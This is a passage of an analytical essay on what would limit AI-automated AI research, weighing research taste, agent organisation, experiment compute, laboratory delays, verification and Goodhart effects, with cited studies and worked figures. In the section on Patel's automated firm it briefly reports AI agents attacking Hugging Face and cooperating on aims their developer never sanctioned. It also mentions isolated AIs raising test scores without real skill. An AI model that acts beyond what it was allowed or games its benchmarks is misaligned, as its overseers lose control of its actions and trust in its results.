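They subtracted a little because copies of one model may share blind spots. The combined estimate was 5.8, and they settled on 5.

The first estimate for the superhuman AI researcher started from a company whose staff all worked 30 times as fast. Each person would have only a thirtieth as much experiment compute per hour of thinking, which would cut the estimated gain from 30 times to about 7. Having 30 times as many researchers would multiply that gain by 3, and making everyone as good as the best would multiply it by another 2.5. A deduction for lack of diversity roughly halved the result, to 26. A second estimate came to 24. It started from the interviews in *Could advanced AI accelerate the pace of AI progress*, where researchers' estimates of the gain from a workforce of fast digital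 copies ranged from 1.5 to 20 times.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also tried applying the method they had used for coders, which multiplies many small gains together, to researchers. It gave a speedup of 417 times, which they rejected as too high. The same method may also overestimate the speedup from coders, so their figure of 5 times could be too high. They acknowledged this, but added that superhuman coders would probably also help a little with choosing experiments, which their estimate ignored.

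Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight acquaintances who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best person instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times faster, or 3.25 times if everyone matched the best person only in research taste. If the two answers are compatible, all other skills together account for a factor of only about 1.9. This supports the view that judgement matters more than engineering, but the evidence is only eight people's opinions about a hypothetical company.

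The later multipliers depend almost entirely on this survey. A superintelligent AI researcher is two such steps above the best human, so Kokotajlo and Lifland squared 3.25, got about 10, and raised the multiplier from 25 to 250. They justified going so far beyond human ability by arguing that taste varies widely among people, with no sign of levelling off at the top, and that human brains are unlikely to be near the limits of intelligence. They guessed that the best possible judgement could be worth at least 1,000 times as much as that of top researchers, but called their reasoning about this ceiling highly speculative.

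Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a critique of AI 2027, considers what a 2,500-fold speedup would require. AI might choose experiments 10 times as well, learn 5 times as much from each, avoid bugs that would have wasted half of them, and use 25 times less computing power per experiment. Any one of these would be a remarkable achievement, according to the critique. The first two are matters of judgement, while the other two depend heavily on good engineering. Each pair multiplies to 50, so even in this extreme case judgement supplies only half of the improvement, counted in doublings.

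### Finding the right trick or hiring fast engineers

Around the start of 2025, several people on the forum LessWrong debated how much cheap AI engineers would help. One sceptic argued that AI progress comes from picking the right trick and applying it to a large enough model. A trick that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and vice versa. For example, rewarding a model for reasoning its way to correct answers would hardly have worked with GPT-2, because it would almost never have reached one. A new trick also has to work alongside the many others already in the system, and fitting it in takes someone who understands the whole system.

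The sceptic concluded that running ten times as many small experiments would add little. Laboratories could already afford plenty of competent engineers, the sceptic argued, so they would have hired more if engineering had been the bottleneck. On this view, AI without full research ability might double the pace of research but would not make it ten times faster.

The main opponent replied that engineering made up most of the labour in AI research and that companies wanted fast, capable engineers about as much as they wanted scientists. The opponent argued that AI could provide engineers no company could otherwise hire, who cost almost nothing, worked ten times as fast and never stopped. Running 50 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a quarter of the time would have cost about $400,000 a year, roughly what a company might pay one senior employee. AI engineers could also make experiments cheaper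 to run, and their judgement might be good enough that people wouldn't have to step in constantly.

Some of this disagreement arose because the two sides were talking about different quantities. The opponent claimed that AI could be as useful as making the human staff ten times as fast, but left open how much experiment compute would limit progress. In the AI Futures Model, making coders ten times as fast is equivalent to having 100 times as many of them, and at the central estimate it doubles the speed of research. The sceptic also gave a doubling, so both could have been right. They still disagreed about whether the thinking of a few senior researchers limits even the labour side, since there is a limit to how fast those researchers can absorb results and commit to a direction.

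Another participant thought small experiments might be more useful than the sceptic supposed. Some studies had run older methods at today's scale and newer methods at the smaller scales used in the past, and as this participant understood them, the newer methods did better at both. The sceptic replied that the size of an improvement can still change greatly with scale, so small tests are a poor guide to which methods deserve a large experiment.

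This debate took place before agents wrote most of the code at a company like Anthropic. The sceptic's doubts that AI could soon do demanding engineering have held up less well than the sceptic's argument about how much that engineering is worth.

### Whether cheap experiments teach taste

Researchers acquire taste largely by running experiments and seeing what happens, so taste depends partly on coding. The argument that judgement is scarce treats the two as separate inputs. If agents set up the experiments, a researcher can try more ideas in a month and get feedback sooner. Automating the coding could therefore improve judgement in both people and AI.

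In the AI Futures Model, an AI's research taste depends on training compute and software efficiency, not on how many experiments the AI has run. If taste also improved with experience of running experiments, coding automation would be more valuable than it is in the model, particularly where experiments are small and quick. Automation would help less with the decisions the sceptic on LessWrong had in mind, because a company can afford only a few very large training runs, however little the code costs.

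Research judgement also goes out of date, because it comes from past experiments and becomes less reliable as the field moves on to new methods and larger models. Faster research makes old experience outdated sooner, so some of the additional experiments would only keep judgement at its present level. How much judgement improves beyond that depends on how well lessons from one kind of experiment apply to others, and on whether what thousands of agents learn reaches whoever chooses the next experiment.

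## The view that organisation matters more than individual intelligence

Making each agent cleverer will not help much if what thousands of agents learn never reaches whoever chooses the next experiment. Some researchers go further and argue that how minds work together matters more than their individual ability. On this view, a laboratory could speed up research a great deal by reorganising the agents it already has.

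### Earlier jumps in intelligence

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), an essay in *Science* by members of a Google research team, argues that every earlier jump in intelligence came from a new kind of group, while individual brains stayed much the same. Primate intelligence rose with the size of social groups, not with the difficulty of the habitat. Language then let people build on what earlier generations knew. Writing, law and bureaucracy created institutions that could plan further ahead than any of their members. A scribe in Sumer could keep the grain accounts without understanding their role in the wider economy.

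Evans and colleagues expect the next jump to come from societies of people and AI agents. An agent with a hard task can already copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results, and a copy that gets stuck can do the same. Evans and colleagues want developers to put as much effort into agent institutions, meaning sets of roles with rules attached, as into the agents themselves. A courtroom works because any qualified person can act as judge or attorney, and a research organisation made of agents might similarly define who proposes experiments and who tries to refute the results. Social scientists have studied team size, hierarchy and the division of labour for a century, but according to Evans and colleagues almost nobody has applied this work to AI reasoning. If that is true, applying it could bring some gains with little effort.

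The primate example is weaker than it looks, because the individuals may have improved too. One common explanation for it, the social brain hypothesis, is that life in larger groups favoured the evolution of more capable brains. The later examples are better, because human brains changed little between the first writing and modern bureaucracy. But this also makes them a poor guide to AI. When brains stay the same, progress has to come from knowledge and organisation, whereas AI companies release more capable models every few months and can improve the individual, the organisation or both. These examples show that organisation can add a great deal, but not that it is what AI research lacks now.

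### Debate inside a single model

Evans and colleagues also cite experiments on AI models. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) examines the text that reasoning models write while working towards an answer. Evans and Agüera y Arcas are among its co-authors.

The team gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models from the same families. Another AI model read the answers and counted passages that resembled a conversation, such as asking and answering a question or switching to a different point of view. Allowing for differences in length, DeepSeek-R1's text was about 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart's to contain questions and answers, and 21 points more likely to contain a change of viewpoint. For QwQ-32B the differences were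 46 and 38 points. On one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly challenged its own assumptions, while the ordinary model went straight to a wrong answer.

This comparison cannot show that the conversation caused the better answers, so Kim and colleagues intervened in a smaller model that imitates DeepSeek-R1. They split the model's internal activity into thousands of features, each active in particular contexts. One feature responded to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", mostly in conversation. They strengthened it while the model played Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

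In a separate experiment, they trained two even smaller models to play the game. Before that, they trained some copies on problems solved through dialogue and others on the same problems solved in a single voice.

| Model | Condition | Accuracy at Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | No change | 27.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | Surprise feature strengthened | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | Surprise feature reversed | 23.8% |
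| Qwen-2.5-3B, 40 training steps | Dialogue first | About 38% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, 40 training steps | Single voice first | About 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 150 training steps | Dialogue first | About 40% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 150 training steps | Single voice first | About 18% |

Accuracy doubled when Kim and colleagues strengthened the surprise feature, but most of that gain seems to be specific to that feature. Strengthening a random conversational feature raised accuracy only about 4 points more than strengthening a random non-conversational one. A model that keeps writing "Oh!" may also just check its work more often. In their statistical analysis, checking, backtracking and similar habits account for a little over a fifth of the effect. They call the rest a direct effect, meaning only that the habits they measured do not explain it.

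The training results are also mixed. A Qwen model trained on neither dialogues nor single-voice solutions began to produce self-questioning and argument in its output, although the researchers rewarded only correct answers and formatting. It eventually caught up with the Qwen model trained on dialogues, so for Qwen the dialogues mainly sped up early learning. For Llama, the gap between the model trained on dialogues and the one trained on single-voice solutions grew as training went on.

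The experiments do not establish Evans and colleagues' claim that conversational structure causally accounts for the advantage of reasoning models on hard problems. The interventions used small models, mostly on an arithmetic game, and Kim and colleagues only observed the large models.

Even if the finding holds for large models, it may be evidence for the value of better reasoning rather than better organisation. The whole debate takes place in one instance, so a laboratory that wanted more of it would train a better reasoner. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the text records a simulated group or one mind imagining a group. In either case, most of the problems of agent coordination are absent. Each voice can read everything the others have written, so none has to decide what to share. The voices also take turns, so they finish no sooner than one voice would. The Qwen model's voices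 competed, but during training the model became little better at reconciling their opposing views.

### A company made of copies

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company with an ordinary structure, with many workers and a management, in which everyone is an AI. He is 25% confident that his outline is roughly right. He developed the essay with Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil. Erdil has doubts about how far automated research effort alone can go, but these are compatible with the essay, which is about firms in general and treats computing power as their limiting factor.

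Patel's company gains most from copying its staff. It could turn one outstanding engineer into a million, each with the same judgement and unwritten know-how. It could also copy a whole team whose members work well together and put the copies on a thousand projects. For narrower jobs it would use distillation, training a smaller, cheaper model to reproduce some of a larger model's abilities. Human companies cannot copy themselves, which is one explanation for why the best of them do not take over every market. An AI company could copy its most successful departments and drop the others.

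Management would change even more. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, knows his company through reports, dashboards and meetings that omit most of the detail. Patel imagines an AI version, "mega-Sundar", whose copies replace all 30,000 of Google's middle managers. The central AI would continually send out specialised copies and absorb what they learn through summaries, shared internal representations or direct changes to its own parameters. Patel thinks spending $100 billion a year on computing power for this one role could be worthwhile.

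In a research laboratory run like this, an AI director would keep track of every failed experiment. It could stop a team from repeating one, or notice that strange results in two distant projects had the same cause. No human research director can do this for thousands of people.

However, a million copies would produce 500 billion tokens in a working day by Chan and colleagues' central estimate, so the leader would have to rely on summaries or on some way of learning from the text in bulk. Whoever summarises a failed experiment has to judge which details will matter later, and that takes research taste. Patel, like Aschenbrenner, thinks copies could share their internal states directly, and he predicts almost no miscommunication. But in a note to the essay he suggests that communicating in discrete tokens may be better, since having to compress information forces the copies to work out what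 they have learned.

Patel also expects the company to be free of the principal-agent problem, in which employees pursue their own aims instead of their employer's. Copies of one model may well agree with one another, but they could still disagree with the company. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated on something OpenAI had not asked for.

Patel's essay assumes AIs that can already do almost anything a person can, including exercise the judgement of the best engineers. This assumption is the most important part of the essay for judging what limits research now, because Patel explains how organisation could multiply existing expert ability but does not show that it could make up for a lack of it.

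### A network of limited agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind make the stronger claim that a group could be generally capable even if none of its members is. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system that can do any task people routinely do. Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that superintelligent abilities were more likely to come from many coordinated AI services than from one all-purpose agent.

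The hypothesis starts from the uneven abilities of AI agents. An agent may solve a hard scientific problem and then fail at something easy, and different agents have different tools. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report:

1. A coordinating agent asks a second agent to find market news and company filings.
2. A third agent extracts the revenue and income figures from the filings.
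3. A fourth agent, which can run code, analyses the trends.
4. The coordinating agent combines the results into a report.

If no agent can do some part of the work, the group can break that part down further, restate it or work on it together. The group might also hire a person for a narrow task while the agents keep setting the goals.

The most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses also have a financial reason to use cheaper specialists and to develop software that sends each task to the right one. How capable the network becomes depends partly on how easily agents can find and use one another. Tomašev and colleagues expect progress to be slow while agents remain hard to connect, and possibly very fast once common standards make it easy. A better coordinating system could even make the whole network suddenly more capable without any improvement in the individual agents,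 which would mean that organisation had been the bottleneck.

Tomašev and colleagues wrote to persuade safety researchers to take the possibility seriously, and they offer little evidence that it is likely. Some of the model weaknesses they relied on have also shrunk. In December 2025 they wrote that most models managed software tasks of less than three hours, but the best models have since far exceeded that limit. The four agents in their example differ mainly in their tools, so one capable agent with all the tools could write the report alone.

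Research is a harder test for the hypothesis, because a network can pass a task to a specialist only if it has one. If every available model has mediocre research taste, the coordinating agent has no better judge to consult. Breaking the task down may not help either. Agents can separately estimate the cost of an experiment, look for earlier attempts and list the possible outcomes, but one of them still has to decide whether the experiment is worth running. Combining the models' judgements could help, but only if they tend to make different mistakes.

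### What human research teams show

Science has already moved from individuals to groups. Between 1955 and 2000, the average number of authors on a science or engineering paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5, and teamwork became more common in 170 of 171 fields. Expensive equipment doesn't fully explain the shift, since it also happened in mathematics, where the share of papers with more than one author rose from 19% to 57%.

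Team papers in science and engineering also received more citations than single-author papers, 1.7 times as many in 1955 and 2.1 times as many by 2000. Excluding self-citations makes little difference. In the 1950s a single author was more likely than a team to write an exceptionally influential paper, but by 2000 a team paper was 6.3 times as likely as a single-author paper to receive at least 1,000 citations.

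These figures are per paper, though, and a team paper takes more people. If a paper by four people gets 2.1 times as many citations as a single-author paper, it gets about half as many per person. Teams may still be worthwhile for problems that nobody could solve alone, but citation counts cannot show whether teams speed up science as a whole.

Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, asked what kind of work teams produce. They analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects using a disruption score, which depends on what later work cites:

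D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

Here i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, j is the number that cite both, and k is the number that cite only its references. If i is 60, j is 20 and k is 20, D is 0.4. A score near 1 means the paper has displaced the work it built on, and a score near −1 means it has developed that work further.

Wu and colleagues found that as teams grew from one member to 50, the average paper fell by 70 percentiles when ranked by disruption. Patents fell by 30 and software by 50. Single authors were 72% more likely than average to produce a paper in the most disruptive 5%. Ten-person teams were 50% more likely than average to produce one in the most cited 5%, but their papers were rarely among the most disruptive. If this pattern applied to AI, a laboratory might want many small, independent groups of agents to look for new directions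 and a few large groups to develop what they found.

Other researchers have since challenged the result. According to *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), disruption rises slightly with team size after corrections for the growing number of citations and other changes over time, by 0.09 standard deviations from two authors to 25. Lin, Li and Wu (2025) defended the original finding in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, arguing that small teams' work can take a decade or more to show its influence, so counting citations for only five years hides their advantage. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) described the debate as unsettled.

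The latest challenge, *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026), covers about 60 million publications and traces the problem to reference lists. Larger teams cite more earlier work. The more references a paper has, the more likely later papers are to cite one of them along with the paper, which lowers its disruption score regardless of what it contributed. When the comparison equalises the number of references, larger teams score as more disruptive, however long the period over which citations are counted. This result directly counters Lin and colleagues' defence and leaves the 2019 result a weak basis for deciding how large teams of agents should be.

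Two teams of the same size can also divide the work differently. Xu, Wu and Evans (*Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, 2022) used contribution statements from 89,575 authors to measure what share of each team helped to lead the research, for example by designing it or interpreting the results. They then trained a model to estimate this share for 16.4 million papers. Its estimates were reasonable but far from exact, with a correlation of 0.66 to the reported shares.

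Flat teams, in which many members lead, more often combined topics that rarely appear together. Their papers received fewer citations in the first ten years and more in the long run. Hierarchical teams more often developed existing ideas, and they made their leaders more productive and their supporting members less so. The same person tended to produce more innovative work on a flatter team of the same size. Xu and colleagues caution that the cause is unclear; for example, a team may share leadership because it is working on something new. Their measure of whether a team develops existing ideas is based on the disputed disruption score, but their measure of novelty is not.

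Patel's company, in which everything follows from one central vision, looks like an extreme hierarchy. If it worked like a hierarchical human team, it might be very good at pursuing a known direction and less good at finding new ones. But the analogy is loose, because a junior researcher usually lacks the leader's experience, whereas each AI copy in Patel's company could lead a project.

### Costs that copies might avoid

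Agents may also be able to work together better than human teams do. Wu and colleagues cite research showing that people in large groups produce fewer ideas, remember less of what they have learned and more often reject outside views. Large teams also need steady funding and success, which pushes them towards safe problems, whereas agents have no careers to protect. Tomašev and colleagues add that one coordinating agent could communicate directly with every other agent, without layers of managers.

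Much of the benefit of a human team comes from its members knowing different things. Copies of one model all start with the same knowledge, so a laboratory would have to make them differ by giving them different information, training or roles.

The human studies also do little to test whether organisation matters more than individual ability. James Evans co-wrote the *Science* essay, the study of reasoning models and both the 2019 and 2022 studies of teams, so these sources are less independent than they may appear. Individuals may matter too, because Wu and colleagues predicted how disruptive a paper would be much better once they accounted for who wrote it. Part of that improvement is automatic, because the data contain only about 2.5 papers per author, and a separate adjustment for each author would fit so few papers closely even if individual ability didn't matter.

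## The view that experiments, data and checking set the pace

Some people think that running experiments and checking results limit the pace of research more than reasoning or coordination does, so improving both would speed up research less than either camp expects. Even a well-organised laboratory with excellent researchers could spend much of its time waiting. Experiments occupy computers for days or months, laboratory mice take time to grow old, and somebody has to check whether each result is true.

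### Five researchers on a 900-fold increase in thinking

On this view, the scarce input in AI research is computing power for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the objection that, beyond some point, extra thinking may add nothing without more computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, leaving 10% for the final training runs of released models.

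*Could advanced AI accelerate the pace of AI progress* reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. Each participant thought of an AI project that had taken them at least a month and estimated how long it would have taken if fast digital copies of the staff had done 900 times as much thinking. They then made the same estimate for several years of AI progress. In this scenario, the copies had their own computing power, while computing power for experiments and training grew at its usual rate.

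The table shows the speedups their answers imply. Designing better experiments mainly takes judgement, and making better use of people and computers mainly takes coordination.

| Researcher | Overall progress | Gain from better-designed experiments | Gain from better use of people and computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 times as fast | 15% | 20% |
| 2 | About 3.3 times | Less than from removing all bugs (1.5 to 2 times) | About the same as from removing all bugs |
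| 3 | 20 times | 2 to 4 times | 10 to 100 times |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 times | 2 to 5 times | Very little |
| 5 | 3 to 10 times | 10% to 15% | 5% |

Most participants named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One pointed out that experiments already had to wait for computers. But participants disagreed widely about what could ease the shortage, especially about whether coordination could. One thought a company of AIs might gain a lot by removing communication bottlenecks and work of doubtful value, but suspected that companies already run the exceptional experiments behind most progress.

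The interviewers recruited people through their own professional networks and thought the participants' views best represented researchers who expect fairly fast progress. The scenario also gave the copies only the skills of the people they replaced, so the answers do not cover AIs with better judgement than any human researcher.

### How far thinking can replace computing power

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. For AI research, a common formula is

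research effort = (γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

K is experiment compute, L is the amount of thinking, and γ sets the weight on compute. When σ is above 1, compute and thinking are substitutes, and enough thinking can make up for any shortage of compute. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and research effort has a ceiling that only more compute can raise. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), which has no ceiling.

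In the table below, γ is 0.5, compute stays at 1, and thinking starts at 1.

| σ | 100 times as much thinking | 10,000 times as much | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times the research effort | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.866 | 6.7 times | 22 times | About 88 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times | No ceiling |
| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times | No ceiling |

The throughput formula in the AI Futures Model has the same form, and its exponent of −0.155 corresponds to a σ of 0.866. Any σ below 1 puts a ceiling on how much research can speed up, but when σ is this close to 1, the ceiling might be very high.

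Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from what AI companies buy. Wages have risen relative to the price of computing power. If labour and computing power are good substitutes, companies should respond by buying much more computing power per employee. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, pay, chip rental prices and the computing power used to train models.

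They analysed the data in two ways. The first measures compute as raw computing power and gives a σ of 2.58, which makes thinking a very good substitute for compute. The second counts how many experiments a company could run on models close to the size of its best one, and gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking adds nothing without more experiments.

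The same spending pattern produces both results. Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper, but an experiment near the size of the best model needs 100 times as much of it, so each experiment costs ten times more. Suppose also that the company spends a growing share of its budget on computing. If computing is measured as raw power, the company is buying more of something that has become cheaper, as it would if it were replacing labour, but if computing is measured in large experiments, the company is paying more for something expensive that it cannot do without.

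Whitfill and Wu had better data for the first version, but if raw computing power were the right measure, accounting for the size of the companies' models should not have changed the result so much. For the second version, they had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, so the data cannot show companies running more or fewer of them as prices change. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

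Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call these findings inconclusive. They suggest randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and experiment compute, or at least asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice the compute, or both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also leaves the question open. Its model covers only how well AI thinking can replace human thinking.

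In Whitfill and Wu's model, a σ below 1 rules out a software intelligence explosion unless improvements get easier to find so quickly that human researchers alone could set one off. But the model does not let better software reduce the compute an experiment needs. If software could do this, a laboratory could run more experiments on the same computers, and the ceiling on progress would rise. This would help only if researchers could learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size. If they kept testing at the size of ever larger models, the larger experiments would use up the compute saved.

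### Ways around a shortage of compute

People who emphasise judgement reply, as Aschenbrenner did, that excellent researchers would get more from each experiment. One participant in *Could advanced AI accelerate the pace of AI progress* thought a few experiments produce most of the value, so a laboratory that picked more of those would gain a lot. AI copies could also read the entire research literature, which no person can do. Another participant thought that good researchers already choose experiments well, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could choose.

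A second reply, which Lifland also gave, is that abundant labour can move to research that needs little compute. Coding time, rather than running time, usually limits small experiments, so automated coders could run many more. Participants also mentioned fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model with extra training, and scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work. One participant thought that talent limits fine-tuning more than compute does.

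These replies are strongest where small experiments predict the results of large ones. Like the sceptic on LessWrong, one participant warned that they do not always, because learning from human ratings works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2. Research that needs little compute can also run out. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of software that uses a chip at 50% efficiency, which no number of agents could make more than twice as fast.

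### Research tasks that AI does not do

Outside AI research, work that computers cannot do at all may matter more than experiment compute. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research as a set of tasks done by people or machines. How much AI speeds up progress depends on three things:

- the share of tasks that AI can do;
- how productive it is at those tasks, compared with what they cost before;
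- how strongly slow tasks hold back the rest.

The number θ measures the strength of these bottlenecks. If θ is 1, the tasks add up, so great success at one makes up for failure at another. Jones mostly uses −1, which gives the slowest tasks far more weight. Amdahl's law averages the speeds of a computer's parts in the same way.

Suppose a laboratory spends a third of its budget on machines and two-thirds on people, and that AI becomes unlimitedly productive at every machine task. With θ at −1, progress becomes

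1 / (2/3)² = 2.25 times as fast

Amdahl's law alone would give a speedup of 1.5 times. Jones's figure is higher because the laboratory spends the money it saves on the remaining tasks. If AI also takes over 90% of what people do, the speedup is 1 / (2/3 × 0.1)², or 225 times.

The next table applies his formula to less extreme cases, assuming that machines already do half of all tasks.

| Share of human tasks that AI takes over | Machines 10 times as productive | 100 times as productive | Unlimited productivity |
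|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 times as fast | 2.0 times | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 2.5 times | 3.4 times | 4 times |
| 50% | 4.1 times | 6.8 times | 9 times |
| 90% | 14 times | 59 times | 225 times |

AI that takes over 90% of human tasks and is 10 times as productive at them speeds up research more than AI that takes over half of them with unlimited productivity. Jones concludes that AI would have to take over roughly half of human research tasks before a tenfold speedup became possible. He expects this to be easier in pure mathematics and software design, which are nearly all thinking, than in drug development or particle physics. The table also assumes that AI improves all the machine tasks. If it improves only half of them, because the rest need microscopes or particle accelerators, the table's figure of 2.25 times falls to 1.44.

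The choice of −1 comes from an earlier study, co-written by Jones, that estimated θ separately for hundreds of fields. The median was about −1. The study compared teams of different people rather than laboratories with better or worse machines, so it is indirect evidence about AI. Jones adds an example from economics, where a computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet understanding of the economy has not advanced nearly as fast.

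His model also keeps the list of tasks fixed, though new tools often change what researchers do. AI might make a slow task unnecessary, or new machines might create extra work for people. The figures are therefore better read as illustrations of how much a few remaining human tasks could matter than as forecasts for any particular field.

### Delays in laboratory science

A laboratory cannot shorten some delays by spending more, such as the wait for mice to age, although in Jones's model more spending can always speed up a slow task. Blekhman's essay *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes many such delays in biomedical research. A successful grant application takes 12 to 18 months, and most proposals need years of revision. Recruiting people for a clinical study takes years. Breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and some disease experiments give no useful result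 until the animals have aged. Ethics committees, biosafety officers and university lawyers may all have to approve the work, and journals can then ask for years of revisions.

Blekhman applies Amdahl's law to an imagined project in which reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of the time, so speeding up both saves less than 5% of the total. But better hypotheses could save far more time than faster reading, for example by sparing a laboratory two failed mouse studies.

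A startup called Capable announced that it could go from designing a drug with AI to having experimental data in 24 hours. According to Blekhman, only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs with AI. To reduce delays, Capable also built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its procedures in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. These steps largely improve the organisation of people, permits and equipment rather than agents. They also shorten only early tests, not long clinical trials.

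AI research has far fewer delays of this kind. A software experiment needs no ethics committee or breeding programme and can often start as soon as a computer is free. But delays limit biology less than Blekhman's list may suggest, because a laboratory can start other projects while it waits. Waiting a year for approval postpones a result by a year, but doesn't necessarily reduce the number of results the laboratory produces each year unless each project depends on the one before.

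Some AI research also has to wait for data from the physical world. One AI researcher interviewed in *Could advanced AI accelerate the pace of AI progress* gave robotics, protein folding and the control of fusion reactors as examples, and thought abundant AI labour would do most good by building laboratories that return physical results quickly.

### When checking becomes the limit

Anthropic expects code review to slow AI development. Checking scientific claims could become a tighter limit, because confirming a claim may require a new experiment. If there are enough claims, a laboratory can test only a small fraction of them.

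An invented example shows why adding an AI checker might not be enough. Agents produce 1,000 findings, of which 50 are correct. The checker accepts 90% of the correct findings and 10% of the wrong ones, so 45 correct findings and 95 wrong ones pass, and only about a third of the accepted findings are correct. With ten times as many agents, ten times as many correct findings would pass, but there would still be about two wrong findings for each correct one.

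If the agents had better judgement and 200 of their 1,000 findings were correct, 180 correct findings and 80 wrong ones would pass. More than two-thirds of the accepted findings would then be true, even though the checker had not improved. Poor reasoning can therefore be part of the reason checking is in short supply. Jones notes that AIs able to verify their own work could do a larger share of research and reduce the need for expensive human checking.

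Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with the parts of AI research that are cheap to check, such as making an existing model run more efficiently, and less with new model designs, which cost more to check. They show how this could produce a spurt of progress that soon fades. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each cost $50 million. If AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper, the total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million, and further improvements to that process save almost nothing.

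### Whether automated AI research would produce general superintelligence

A company could overcome all these limits within AI research and still fail to build an AI that is better than people at everything else. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research will not quickly produce general superintelligence, because the AIs would lack feedback from most kinds of work. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An isolated group of AIs might keep raising its test scores without getting better at the work the tests are supposed to represent.

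Reed argues that AI models are good at programming partly because the internet contains huge amounts of code. For most other work, it contains descriptions and advice but no step-by-step record of somebody doing the work. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. A model can write persuasive strategy advice for a board game and still play the game badly, because nothing in its training rewarded winning.

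Reed says simulations would not solve the problem, because AIs cannot build a good test of a skill they do not understand. Even in programming, automatic grading can be misleading. He reports that on SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Some information, such as exactly what customers will pay for a new product, does not exist until people act. Reed therefore expects progress towards general superintelligence to depend on companies using AI throughout the economy and sharing what happens.

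Cunningham and colleagues also separate narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. In their model, the narrow abilities can accelerate while the broad ones do not. So even if Reed is right about general superintelligence, AI could still greatly speed up AI research and other work with reliable tests. But a company that wants its research to produce a generally capable model also needs a way to tell whether it has succeeded, and in that case Reed's objection applies to AI research itself.

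Reed admits that his claim about what data the companies have is partly a guess. His evidence that training carries over poorly from one task to another comes largely from current methods, such as engineers spending a week building a practice environment for a single weakness. Automated engineers could build such environments much faster, and Cunningham and colleagues think AI might help design them. That would give models more practice, but somebody would still have to check that success in an artificial environment carried over to the real task.

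### Learning from less data and on the job

People often manage in a new job without prior practice because they learn as they go. AI may still lack two abilities that could let it do the same. One is data efficiency, which means learning more from each example. The other is continual learning, which means retaining and building on what it learns from experience without waiting for the next round of training. An AI with both might be inexperienced when released but become an expert within days of starting work.

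Reed answers that data efficiency cannot help where there is no data. He also argues that a laboratory cannot develop a good method of continual learning without comparing methods on a wide range of real problems, which evolution had when it shaped human learning.

The first answer is strong if an AI gets all its experience inside the data centre, but much weaker if it can gather even a little outside. The second assumes that a learning method developed on artificial problems would fail on real ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built only to raise benchmark scores might instead discover a very data-efficient way to learn during use, and that narrow progress would then quickly become broad. They present this as a possibility and give no evidence that it will happen.

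Evidence from past progress conflicts on whether better algorithms can make up for missing data. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most apparent progress in algorithms has come from better data, which suggests that an isolated laboratory would run short of data. They also cite a finding by Anson Ho and others that most algorithmic progress lets models do more with the data they have. A more direct test would be to develop a learning method entirely on software, games and mathematics, then measure how quickly an AI using it learns an unfamiliar job from real feedback.

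## How much faster research goes when more researchers work in parallel

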